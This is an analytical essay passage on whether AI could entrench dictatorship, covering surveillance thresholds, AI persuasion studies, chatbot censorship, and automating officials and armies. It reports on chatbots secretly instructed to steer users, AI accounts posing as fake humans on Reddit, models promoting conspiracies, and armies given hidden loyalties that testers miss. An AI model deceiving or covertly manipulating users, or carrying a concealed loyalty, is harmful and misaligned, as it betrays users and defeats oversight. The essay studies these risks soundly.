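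Officials bought more security AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it. To rule out other causes, such as a local economic boom, the economists repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather combined with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The effect was then larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

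It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Police buy face recognition where there is trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how prefectures responded to weather that favoured unrest. Such weather generally led to more unrest, but a stock of security AI one standard deviation larger reduced this effect by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference, which suggests that recordings deter few people unless the people in them can be identified.

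Face recognition bought by hospitals, schools, banks and similar bodies did not have the same effect, so the result does not simply reflect calmer places buying more technology. Accounting for police hiring hardly changed the result. But the economists could not assign AI to prefectures at random, and police who bought it may have changed their methods in other ways at the same time. The main estimate is also imprecise, and its simplest version is only just distinguishable from zero.

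Another weakness is that the count of unrest depends on news reports about a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that the pattern is similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

The study also offers evidence on cost. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers and putting a larger share of recruits in desk jobs instead of on patrol. To some extent, spending on repression also paid for improvements in the technology. Firms that won their first security contract after local unrest had produced about 49 per cent more software two years later, including products for ordinary commercial customers.

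### The calibration dilemma

In November 2022, less than two years after the unrest data in *AI-tocracy* end, protests broke out in cities across China. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such surprises will continue however good AI becomes. They accept that AI can identify a person whose picture the police already have. They think it is much worse at finding unsuspected opponents among millions of ordinary people, because any system that estimates risk needs a threshold for flagging someone as a threat. A low threshold flags many innocent people, while a high one misses many real threats. They call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

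Few people organise opposition, so even a small error rate means wrongly flagging many others. In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, 10,000 are organising against the government. With a loose threshold for flagging people, the country's surveillance system catches 99 per cent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. With a strict threshold, it catches 70 per cent and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent.

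| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 9,900 | 7,000 |
| Organisers missed | 100 | 3,000 |
| Innocent people flagged | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Organisers as a share of all flagged | 1% | 41% |

The loose threshold catches nearly every organiser and correctly clears 99 per cent of innocent people, but about 99 of every 100 people it flags have done nothing. The police can either investigate a million people to find fewer than ten thousand organisers, or ignore most of the list and lose its benefit. The strict threshold produces a list short enough to use, but it misses 3,000 organisers, who may be the most careful ones.

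Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons why better software will not end the problem. People adapt, for example by leaving their phones at home or inventing new code words, so a model trained on last year's data may be detecting habits that dissidents have since dropped. The data also pass through officials, who may hide trouble to look competent or exaggerate it to look vigilant.

Their main example is China's "zero-covid" policy. Its Health Code app came closer than social credit ever did to rating the whole population automatically. It gave people a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public place or leave home. The authorities set it to miss as few infections as possible, so it sent healthy people into quarantine, often without an explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in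 Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper in what became known as the White Paper protests. On 7 December the government abruptly lifted most restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this swing from tight to loose control "threshold whiplash".

The example supports only part of their argument. The Health Code classified people by their risk of infection and was not designed to find dissidents. In Henan, officials deliberately abused the system, and a more accurate model would not have stopped them. The protesters were also angry about the lockdowns themselves, which would have been unpopular even if every code had been correct. The episode does show that people will turn against an automatic system once its errors and abuses affect enough of them.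 Surveillance designed to pick out individuals also did not prevent a protest that needed little organising.

Surveillance worked better after a protest than before it. According to Ryan and colleagues, police traced even protesters who had covered their faces and never dealt with an officer, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. Finding out who had been there was much easier than predicting who might protest, because phone records and cameras had already narrowed the search.

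### How a government could live with the errors

The figures in the table are for a system that examines each person once. A government could instead have a cheap model screen everyone and a better one re-examine the people it flags. The loose threshold flags about 1.01 million people. If a stronger model costing $5 per million tokens read everything those people had written and said in a year, at 10,000 words a day each, it would cost about $24 million. If this second model kept 95 per cent of the organisers and cleared 95 per cent of the innocent people, the list would shrink to 9,405 organisers and about 50,000 innocent people. Another round with the same accuracy would leave about 8,900 organisers and 2,500 innocent people, which is more organisers and fewer innocent people than the strict threshold flags.

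This calculation depends on each model making different mistakes from the one before, but often they will make the same ones. A choir leader who books halls, keeps lists of phone numbers and complains about the town council may look like an organiser to any model that reads her messages. To clear her, the police may need new evidence, such as a conversation with a neighbour, which takes human time. The government also cannot easily measure its models' accuracy, because it does not know who the real organisers are, and some of them will not decide to act until the week of the protest.

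Anastasopoulos and Lian maintain that better AI can only shift the trade-off, not remove it. That is true of any system that makes errors, but a ruler does not need to remove it. If AI cuts false positives from a million to a few thousand while still catching most organisers, the government may willingly accept the remaining errors. Whether AI can do this is an empirical question that cannot be answered from their arithmetic or the invented figures above.

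Surveillance can also frighten people without being accurate. East Germans behaved as though the Stasi was listening when it usually was not, and a government may get the same obedience just by boasting of its AI. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept this and call the result a "dictator's dividend", but they consider it fragile. People who hide their opinions out of fear also hide them from the government, which may then mistake silence for support. And once people have seen the system fail, they may stop fearing it. The home visits after the White Paper protests suggest that a government can keep people afraid without catching every protester, as long as those it does catch tell their friends.

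Finally, some rulers do not much mind punishing innocent people. False positives are a problem for rulers when they alienate people whose support the rulers need, or when a court can overturn the punishment. Chinese courts rarely overturn punishments, and they acquitted 418 people in 2024. How much false positives matter also depends on the penalty. If a warning visit took one officer one working day, about 4,000 officers could visit all one million people on the loose list within a year. A government could warn everyone on that list and arrest only those on the strict one, so it would not have to choose a single threshold.

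Iran's rulers went much further in January 2026, when millions of people demonstrated in all 31 provinces despite the surveillance cameras. The regime survived by shooting into the crowds, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. Force on that scale requires people willing to use it, but it doesn't depend on an accurate list of organisers.

Errors do a ruler even less harm when they fall on a minority that most of the population doesn't identify with. In Xinjiang, Chinese police already single out Uyghurs by ethnicity, and software trained on such policing is likely to repeat its bias. Ryan and colleagues note that the most intrusive forms of surveillance began in Xinjiang and then spread to parts of China where most people are Han, the country's ethnic majority.

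## Propaganda and manipulation: can AI change what a population believes?

A government can use surveillance to learn what its people think, and Bengio's second premise is that AI could also help it change what they think. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in democracies in which paid volunteers discuss a political question with a chatbot for about ten minutes. These conversations often change opinions. To change the beliefs of a whole population, a government would also have to repeat the message for years, get people to listen, and outweigh whatever else they hear and see.

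### What a state can do with a language model

The simplest way to use AI for manipulation is to produce more propaganda. A language model can rewrite one message thousands of times so that readers and spam filters don't recognise the copies, and software can post the results through false accounts. But authoritarian governments already produced propaganda on a large scale before AI. The political scientists King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that people working for the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly to praise the country or change the subject.

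An operator can tailor propaganda to a person by adding personal details to an AI model's instructions and asking for arguments that would appeal to someone like that. A tenant might read that a new tax will pay for housing, while a shopkeeper reads that it will replace a business levy. Governments could take the personal details from their surveillance records.

A chatbot can also converse with people one at a time. It processes the conversation so far before each reply, so unlike a poster or a broadcast, it can answer each person's own objections. This used to take a trained human for every conversation. At the 2025 prices of Google's small Gemini model, which included 40 cents per million tokens written, a conversation with six 300-word replies would cost about a fifth of a cent, or about $2 million for a billion people. With a model fifty times as expensive, the total would be about $100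 million.

Finally, a government can shape the answers of chatbots that people already bring their questions to, so it does not have to find an audience. Developers can leave material out of the training text, reward the model in later training for answers the government prefers, give it hidden instructions, or attach a filter that blocks some questions and deletes some replies. In China, rules in force since August 2023 require providers of public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

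### Does tailoring make propaganda more persuasive?

The experiment that Bengio cited in 2024 examined the effect of tailoring arguments to the listener. The working paper available to him then, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), covered 820 people, and the published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900. Each participant, recruited in the United States, spent ten minutes debating a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms, with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's survey answers on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

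When GPT-4 had the survey answers, its odds of increasing a participant's agreement were 81 per cent higher than those of a human opponent who lacked them. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in an even contest. Without the survey answers, GPT-4's lead over humans was small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal information beat humans, but it cannot establish that the information was the reason. The published article had concluded that it was. *Author Correction* (September 2026) fixed a calculation error in that article, and the difference between GPT-4 with the survey answers and GPT-4 without them was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07, not 0.04).

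A much larger experiment suggests that tailoring adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of tailoring, and gave some models demographic facts about the participant and the participant's own explanation of their opinion. Tailoring moved opinions by an average of 0.43 extra points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found little evidence that tailored messages worked much better than a single generic one.

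A security service knows far more about people than these researchers did, including their debts, affairs and private messages. Nobody has publicly tested whether a chatbot given that information would be more persuasive. The most obvious use of such information is blackmail, which can make people obey without changing what they believe.

### Why conversations with AI are persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their 2025 experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, talked to a model that tried to change their opinion, and then rated their agreement again. A conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by GPT-4o, and 52 per cent more persuasive than one by GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction, so the size of the advantage probably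 depends on the model and on what the conversation is compared with.

Instructing models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values did less well. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

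A government would not need the largest model to change people's opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, write at least twelve possible replies at each turn of a conversation. A second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, then chose the reply it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This raised the small model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Bengio's prediction about additional training was therefore broadly right, but fine-tuning, the method he named, had no significant effect when the researchers used it to make models copy successful conversations.

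In June 2026 some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled humans in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and could win up to £1,000. Other human persuaders were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table gives the average change in opinion, in percentage points, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

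| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had been inaccurate.

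In a separate test, AI and canvassers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. These sums are tiny, but they show that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured sizeable effects on political behaviour. According to the June study, that paper found that effects on opinion and on action can be unrelated, and that the fact-heavy style is less effective at getting people to act. A government that persuades people to approve of a policy may therefore not have persuaded them to act in support of it.

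AI is also persuasive when it argues for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that argued for a theory substantially increased belief in it, while models that argued against it reduced belief. Participants rated the models that argued for the theory as more informative. A later correction reversed the increase in belief. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, but a government that runs its own model can give it the opposite instruction and prevent the correction.

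### When the chatbot hides its purpose

In all these experiments, participants used the chatbot to discuss a chosen political question. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what a secretive government might do. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

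Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. But if that effect shrank to a seventh of its size, as the effects in the June 2026 study did within five to ten months, it would still be about three percentage points.

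Openness itself probably does not explain the difference. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, found that telling participants the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation was about a single subject, while the covert chatbot had to wait for that subject to come up and could not dwell on it without making users suspicious. A government that conceals its attempt to persuade therefore gives up much of what makes conversation persuasive. It could make its whole case by arguing openly, but people in a free country could end the conversation. *Just the Facts* also told participants only what the AI was trying to do, not who was behind it, so people might still resist more if they knew that the persuader was their government.

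A one-point shift among 100 million users would be a million people, enough to decide a close election. A chatbot could also try to persuade users on many subjects for years, though it is unknown whether the effect would keep growing. A one-point shift would matter less to an authoritarian government that already controls the vote count.

Hidden influence is much stronger when people ask for advice and have no settled opinion. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people AI advisers for everyday decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a quarrel. When advisers were secretly instructed to promote a worse option, the odds that participants preferred it were five to eight times higher. For financial decisions, 87 and 79 per cent of participants called the two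 kinds of misleading adviser helpful, compared with 98 per cent for the honest one.

Experts defer to AI as well. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts work with an AI agent that, unknown to them, favoured one of two defensible methods. The analysts went along with the agent 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

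Velez and colleagues tried to reverse opinions that people already held. The analysts were choosing between two reasonable methods, and the agent gave them a reason to pick one. Most people have no firm opinion on most of what a government does. An official who asks a chatbot which of two policies to recommend, or a citizen who asks what a new law means, may be easier to influence than someone with a long-held view on taxes.

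AI posing as human has also done well in public debate, at least with an audience that wanted to hear counterarguments. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the AI accounts were more successful than about 98 per cent of real users. The accounts also used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch nevertheless thinks AI's general persuasive ability is between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, because it has had so little visible influence on the world.

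### From volunteers to a population

Even a very persuasive conversation can have little effect on a population if few people take part. In the June 2026 study, AI initially moved opinions by 12.9 points among participants who later took a follow-up survey. Five to ten months later, the effect had fallen to 1.9 points. If a campaign invited everyone to such a conversation and one person in twenty accepted, the population's average opinion would move by about 0.6 points at first and be about 0.1 points from where it started after five to ten months.

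Reaching people is therefore the main problem. AI makes the conversation almost free, but campaigns still have to pay to reach voters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that, with this expense included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Campaigns may also annoy the people they contact. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Americans and Britons found outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it was meant to persuade them.

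The volunteers in these studies had agreed to talk about politics, and many were paid by the hour. When the 2026 researchers grouped people by age, politics and other traits, they found that AI was more persuasive than humans in nearly every group, but they could not examine people who would never have signed up. Someone who avoids politics might be easier to persuade because they have fewer arguments ready, or they might ignore the chatbot.

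Most of the experiments also each concerned a single policy that many people had never thought hard about. Support for a candidate seems harder to shift. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes a study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which a conversation of about six minutes moved American voters' support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. That is still more than campaign advertisements usually achieve. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, likewise found that seven leading models outperformed advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Loyalty to a regime may be even harder to create, because it depends partly on wages, prices and how the police behave, which people can judge for themselves.

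The effects of persuasion fade, though not always quickly. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, when the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Repeating the persuasion might keep opinions from drifting back, but none of these experiments did so for long enough to find out.

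In a democracy, rival parties can both use persuasive chatbots, so much of their influence may cancel out, and a voter who hears one side's claims can ask the other side's chatbot about them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies have had this technology for some time and there is still no evidence that it works outside experiments. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that AI already controls elections, but a weaker one against small covert effects, because nobody would notice a one-point change in opinion without a control group.

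### Chatbots that leave things out

Chatbots in authoritarian countries already give politically selective answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares how Chinese models and models from elsewhere responded to 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused substantially more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so Chinese technology or the Chinese market cannot fully explain it. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language made less difference than the model's origin. Pan and Xu caution that they compared the models at only one time and did not prove that government pressure caused the difference.

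Russian chatbots show a similar pattern. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer Russian-language questions about political figures. Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Some of the refusals probably occurred because the model did not recognise a name.

A slanted answer is harder for users to notice than a refusal, which at least shows them that something is missing. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and judged how favourable each description was. The figures described favourably differed between models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West. They also differed between Chinese models intended for domestic users and those intended for users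 abroad, which suggests that a developer's intended market matters as well as its country. American models differed from one another on progressive values, so slant alone does not prove censorship.

These researchers measured what chatbots write, not what their users come to believe. The small, one-point effect that Velez and colleagues found may not apply to censorship, because their chatbot argued with opinions people already had, whereas censorship can stop an opinion from forming. A student who has never heard of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 has no opinion about them, and can't form one from a chatbot that changes the subject. School textbooks and search engines in China already withheld this kind of information. A chatbot can make the omission harder to notice, because it writes a friendly answer that seems complete.

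### Influence operations and their reach

In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University used documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy to describe a more ambitious system. According to the documents, the system collects social media posts, builds psychological profiles of the people who wrote them, and generates tailored posts for false accounts that adapt to replies. Goldstein and Benson said the company had used it in Hong Kong and Taiwan and had profiles of at least 117 members of the United States Congress. GoLaxy denied building such a bot network or doing psychological profiling. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to sell, but they do not show that the system changed anybody's mind.

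The propaganda operations that AI companies have caught generally reached few people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 false accounts for clients in several countries and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, said in June 2025 that AI had not generally brought the operations more engagement.

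These figures come only from operations that were caught, and better-hidden ones may be more effective. Likes and shares also don't capture private conversations, which the experiments suggest are more persuasive than posts. Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2026 that covert operations now reportedly use AI to converse with the public. A fake account that spends a month befriending fifty people would barely show up in engagement statistics.

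Some propaganda campaigns don't aim to persuade anybody. A police team can succeed by sending a critic hundreds of abusive messages or by filling a protest hashtag with advertisements. These tactics need large quantities of cheap text.

### When one government controls every channel

A government that controls the media, the internet and the approved chatbots escapes some of the limits on persuasion because it can reach everyone, repeat its message for years and silence rivals. It can even force people to have the kind of open conversation with a chatbot that worked so well in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, for example by making a weekly session a condition of keeping a job.

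People can be exposed to propaganda without paying attention to it. In 2019 the Chinese Communist Party introduced Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app on which users earn points for reading articles and answering quizzes about the party leader Xi Jinping's ideas. Many employers pressed their staff to use it, and some users wrote programs that collected the points for them. A chatbot could detect such tricks by asking questions in its own words. But it could not easily tell whether people sincerely agreed or were pretending, and people who know that the state is recording the conversation have good reason to pretend.

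People also don't necessarily seek other views when they can. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave some of about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities free tools to bypass internet censorship. About half never used them, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news. When the economists also temporarily paid students to read such news, many kept reading after the payments stopped, and they became more critical of the government. Censorship there depended partly on students' lack of interest, which a convenient state chatbot would probably reinforce. But a few months of reading other news was enough to change beliefs they had formed under censorship.

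Foreign media can sometimes help an authoritarian regime. The political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared East Germans who could receive West German television with those around Dresden who could not. Those with access were more satisfied with the communist regime, probably because Western entertainment made life more bearable. A government that only needs people to be passive may therefore benefit more from chatbots that entertain them than from chatbots that persuade them.

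AI may also be better suited to producing doubt than loyalty. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident of their political opinions for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident, even when the AI argued for what they already believed. This effect would be more useful to a dictatorship that wants its critics to feel unsure and give up than to one that wants people to make sacrifices for it. The experiments concerned issues such as housing and immigration, so applying the results to feelings about a regime is a guess.

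The evidence supports a weaker version of Bengio's premise. A government with full control could use AI to keep many people uninformed and uncertain at low cost, and to influence the practical decisions they ask it about. Nobody has shown that AI could make a population sincerely believe in a government that treats it badly.

### Can citizens use AI to check their government?

AI might also make propaganda less effective, because citizens can use it to check official claims. Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that AI could shift power towards citizens by making knowledge easier to obtain. Comparing a minister's speech with the evidence, or with what the minister said three years ago, used to take time and expertise. If anyone can do it in a minute, politicians have more reason to avoid dubious claims. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which researching political questions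 with AI improved participants' knowledge about as much as ordinary internet searches did.

Citizens can monitor politicians, too. In Brazil in 2016, activists started Operação Serenata de Amor, a project whose software, Rosie, searched parliamentarians' expense claims for suspicious items and published what it found. The project depended on public expense records and the freedom to publish, both of which a dictatorship can withhold.

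Page's own condition is that AI must serve each user's interests, and that competition and openness must limit AI companies' power to slant its answers. This condition fails where the government decides which chatbots people may use and what those chatbots may say. A citizen who asks an approved chatbot whether the official harvest figures are true may get the same figures back, with a fluent explanation of why they are right.

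The government's control would be incomplete. People can reach foreign chatbots through the same tools that Chen and Yang gave their students, if they want to and dare to. They can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, and other developers can retrain such a model to answer questions its makers taught it to avoid. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained this way. The full model needs far more powerful hardware than most households have, so for now this option mainly helps organisations and determined specialists.

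Citizens may still find an approved chatbot useful against lower officials. Chinese censors have often tolerated complaints about local government while suppressing calls for collective action, and a chatbot that helps a villager cite the right regulation in a land dispute does the central government little harm. It may even help the central government find out which local officials are causing trouble. But the government also learns who is complaining. When someone asks a state-run chatbot whether a minister has lied, the state learns of their suspicion and has their name and phone number.

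## Enforcement: can AI replace the people a dictator depends on?

A government that knows a critic's name still needs people to question, dismiss or arrest the critic. Bengio's third premise is that AI will reduce rulers' need for these people. If he is right, authoritarian rule could last much longer, because dictators have often fallen when their officers and officials deserted them.

In his 2024 essay for the Aspen Institute, Bengio starts from the claim that one person cannot easily defeat a majority that can communicate and coordinate. But numbers alone have protected few people from dictators. Erich Honecker ruled more than 16 million East Germans for eighteen years because an organised minority worked for him and the majority could not organise. The balance of power is between a ruler with his helpers and everybody else, and the helpers come from the population they have to control.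 They may have relatives among the protesters, and they can see when a regime is losing. Bengio thinks the first superintelligence could upset this balance, partly because whoever controlled it might be able to stop others from building one.

In Romania in December 1989 the army changed sides, and three days later a firing squad shot the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. But a single refusal is rarely enough. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing, and other officers led it into the city without him.

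Steven Feldstein told the Human Rights Foundation that from 1945 to the late 1980s autocrats most often lost power in coups by rivals inside their own regimes. Mass protest is now the greater threat to a typical dictatorship, according to Democracy Digest, though protesters have a much better chance if soldiers and police will not stop them. Democracy Digest cites an estimate by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since, and it links the increase to digital technology. AI can explain at most part of the increase, since face recognition on a national scale became possible only in the 2010s.

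### Loyal or competent

Rulers have to choose helpers partly for loyalty, which makes their governments worse. Political scientists call this the loyalty–competence trade-off. A talented general can win wars but is also well placed to mount a coup. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin added in 2011 that a competent adviser is better at judging when the ruler is weak and betrayal is likely to succeed. Many dictators therefore appoint relatives and mediocrities. Stalin's purges of the late 1930s killed three of the Soviet Union's five marshals, and in the winter of 1939–40 his army performed badly against Finland, a country with a small fraction of the Soviet population.

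AI seems to offer a ruler two ways around his dependence on subordinates, according to *The AI Autocrat*, a *Foreign Affairs* article of 1 October 2026 by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier. He could use it to watch them more closely or to replace them. Gunitsky summarises the argument in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) and explains why he expects both approaches to disappoint.

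### Watching the officials

A ruler has usually had to rely on some officials to report on others, and those who report have interests of their own. Software can compare records directly and flag changes in an official's spending or meeting schedule. China tried this with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from over 150 official databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, and Gunitsky suspects that it had worked too well.

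The South China Morning Post reported that year that only 30 counties and cities had used the system. Local officials were therefore resisting a trial that the national leadership had not insisted on. They had much less success resisting Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, in which ordinary investigators punished more than a million officials over the same years. A ruler may also prefer to leave such a system switched off, because the chance to take bribes is one of the privileges that keep officials loyal, and if he removes it he has to reward them in some other way.

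Elected leaders with authoritarian ambitions may gain more from this kind of monitoring than established dictators do, because they inherit a civil service they did not choose. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, points out that civil servants can resist abuses of power by delaying, leaking and refusing to cooperate, because politicians cannot observe everything they do. Governments now hold far more data about their staff than they used to, and AI can merge records once kept in separate systems. Nagawa argues that illiberal leaders can already use AI to identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

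A dictator who knows who is disloyal still needs people to act on that knowledge. Those henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey, which Jie (Jason) Lian calls authoritarian AI's "last-mile problem" in the *Journal of Democracy* (October 2026). If software identified half the police in a province as unreliable, the ruler would have to send other police to arrest them, and the police he sent might sympathise with their colleagues.

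### Doing without them

Replacing people altogether would solve that problem, and Russian state television says it has begun doing so. In 2024 Margarita Simonyan, editor-in-chief of the state network RT, said that a "significant proportion" of its presenters did not exist and that AI had generated their faces and voices. Techdirt's *Editor in Chief of RT, Russia's Main Propaganda Network* (2024) questioned whether to believe her. Simonyan was pleased that such presenters need no salary and that the police will never search their homes. They also won't protest the way Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022, when she ran onto the set of Russia's main evening news with an anti-war sign. But Ovsyannikova was an editor, so replacing the presenters would not have removed her. To prevent protests like hers, her channel would have to automate most of the newsroom.

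Some governments have announced much larger plans. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates promised that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are statements of intent. Even if a government automated half of its operations, measured by the number of forms and applications it handles, it could still need its officials for the decisions that matter most to a ruler.

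*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) extends the argument to AI that would surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. A head of state could staff the government and army with such systems and have them obey only him. Strikes would have little effect, because machines could do the strikers' work. The ruler could eventually replace even the people who had helped him to power.

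A plot with fewer helpers is also easier to hide. Suppose that a plan to seize power needs 1,000 people, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If AI cut the number of people needed to ten, the chance would be about 99 per cent.

80,000 Hours describes three ways to gain control of an automated army. Its builders might train it to obey a particular official instead of the law, somebody might give it a secret loyalty that testers fail to find, or an attacker might hack it. Plotters might not need to control most of the army, since a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest not to intervene. 80,000 Hours expects armies to be cautious about giving machines this much independence, but fears that competition between countries will rush them.

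Some political scientists doubt that AI will remove people from government. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) regard the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence as a leftover from 1990s science fiction, and they argue that even AGI would not produce a truly "post-human bureaucracy". An idea's origin is weak evidence of whether it is true, but their point about bureaucracy is harder to dismiss, because someone has to decide what the machines are for and what to do when a ruler's orders conflict.

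### The engineers in the palace

Gunitsky and Schneier argue that, for the foreseeable future, a ruler who automates his government will depend on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain its AI. They call these people "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors and auctioned the throne in AD 193. The engineers' work is too technical for the ruler to judge, and they can change which threats the system flags or delay an alert by a few hours. When Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might depend on software whose engineers had already made a deal with the rebels.

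Russia's government already makes concessions to keep its programmers. Many left the country after the invasion of Ukraine, and the government responded with deferments from conscription, tax exemptions for their employers and subsidised mortgages. A government may need only a few engineers for an AI system, but it does not know in advance which ones, so it has to keep the whole profession content.

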